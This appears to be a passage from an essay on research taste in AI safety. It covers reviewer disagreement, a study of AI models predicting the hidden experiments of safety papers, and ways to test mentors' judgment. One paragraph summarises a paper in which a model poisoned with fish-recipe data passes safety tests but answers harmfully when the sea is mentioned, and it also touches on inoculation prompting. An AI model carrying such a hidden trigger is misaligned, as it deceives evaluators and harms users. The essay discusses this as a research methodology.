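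The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of *TASTE* objected that this wasn't enough for a considered opinion. Real reviewers are often rushed too, but the low agreement may say more about haste than about taste. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
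| Someone misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Someone didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, for example from a technique | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Better writing and a good list of earlier work might remove much of the 37% in the top four rows. Experiments could settle some of the 23%. The 21% is a disagreement about what matters, and practice with a mentor won't show which side is right. These figures count only reasons people could state in conversation, so they leave out any difference in perception the researchers couldn't describe.

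### Guessing the rest of a paper

Roytburg and Shi (2026), in *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, tried a different test in July. They took four recent safety papers, kept the main finding and hid the follow-up experiments. Seven AI models then proposed up to 64 experiments for each paper. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether any proposal matched the hidden experiments, though the scores it gave itself didn't look inflated.

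With 64 proposals per attempt and four attempts each, the models together found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another and 7 of 9 in a third, but only 2 of 7 in the fourth. The fourth paper showed that a model trained partly on recipes for poisonous fish dishes could pass standard safety tests, yet give harmful answers when a question mentioned the sea. The five experiments the models missed concerned *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train a model on bad examples while telling it to behave badly, so that it is less likely to behave badly elsewhere. The researchers had seen that this remedy might hide the same flaw.

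Making that connection may have taken taste, but it may also have been just one of many reasonable next steps. The models proposed others, such as measuring how closely a question must resemble the fish recipes before the model misbehaves, and got no credit for them. Roytburg and Shi acknowledge that a good plan need not match the published one.

Even the high scores are weak evidence of taste, because the models had 64 guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 6 of the 8 experiments in the most predictable paper, but a researcher would still have had to pick those 6 out of the 64. With only four guesses, it recovered about two. Giving the models four guesses and a budget for running the experiments would come closer to the choice a researcher faces.

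A commenter pointed out that the study had reported two models as having memorised a paper published after their training ended. Roytburg accepted that the check for memorisation was poor, and further checks found no evidence that memorisation explained the results.

### What could go into a better guide

Much of the know-how in these examples could be written down now. Roytburg and Shi describe how an earlier team trained a model on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers about unrelated topics. The team trained another model on secure code to check that the insecurity was responsible. It also checked that the first model still refused harmful requests, which ruled out the explanation that training had merely removed its safeguards. A guide could list such checks by type of claim, with the mistake each one catches. It could also include the fish paper's check of testing the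 model on questions that resemble its training data.

Other skills probably need demonstration. Nanda describes unease about an experiment that leaves too many other explanations open, and excitement at a pattern that looks like real structure instead of noise. A beginner won't learn to feel these things about a graph just by reading his description. A mentor can go through twenty graphs and say which ones deserve another day's work. Recordings of mentors doing this might be nearly as good, if students had to commit to an answer before hearing the mentor's. Until somebody tries that, it's too early to say that the skill can only be taught in person.

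A guide can't settle whether results from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, or whether the field should spend more on conceptual work, but it can describe each position and the evidence that would count against it. A mentor who presents one of these positions as good taste is passing on an opinion, and the student may not notice for years.

### Who checks the mentors?

A mentor's intuition deserves trust if the work gives regular cues and prompt feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argued. Designing experiments often meets these conditions, but choosing research that will make future AI safer doesn't, because the outcome may be years away and depend on many other things. Mentors also rarely find out what would have happened to the projects they turned down.

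The number of projects is a problem even when the results are clear. Suppose a mentor picks the better of two projects with probability $p$. To have an 80% chance of telling this from coin-tossing, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an observer needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

choices with known outcomes. A mentor who is right 75% of the time needs 29. One who is right 60% of the time needs 194, which at four projects a year would take nearly half a century.

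In practice, people judge mentors by their citations, their former students' jobs and the respect of colleagues. All three depend partly on the judgment of the same community, so they can't reveal a mistake that the community shares. A model trained on journal decisions has the same limitation.

### Practices worth testing

Mentors could build a record much faster by predicting the results of experiments. If a mentor and a fellow each predicted three results a week, they would have 36 predictions each after twelve weeks, enough to distinguish a mentor who is right 75% of the time on even bets from one who is guessing. They would have to write down their predictions before seeing any data, and include some experiments whose outcome isn't obvious. The record would also show whether the fellow's predictions were becoming more accurate or only more like the mentor's. It would be little help in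 judging their choice of projects.

To test reviewers' judgment, a funder could fund a few randomly chosen proposals that reviewers rejected, alongside the ones they liked. After two years, other researchers could judge all the results without knowing which proposals had been rejected. These researchers would still share the field's assumptions, so it would help to agree beforehand on some outcomes that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a method still works on a model released after the project ended.

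Research logs are worth testing as teaching material. One group of new fellows could work through a log, making each decision themselves before seeing what the researchers chose, while another group spent the same amount of time reading the finished paper. Both groups would then predict the results of new experiments. If the first group did better, the field could use logs to train far more people than its mentors can take on. The logs would have to include abandoned projects, or students would learn only from successful ones.

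Papers could also report how hard the work was, as Collins proposed for physics, by stating how many training runs failed, how long the first success took and which settings the researchers tried and dropped. Writing this down would take an afternoon. A programme like MATS could ask half its fellows to do it and see whether later fellows reproduce that half's results sooner than the other half's.
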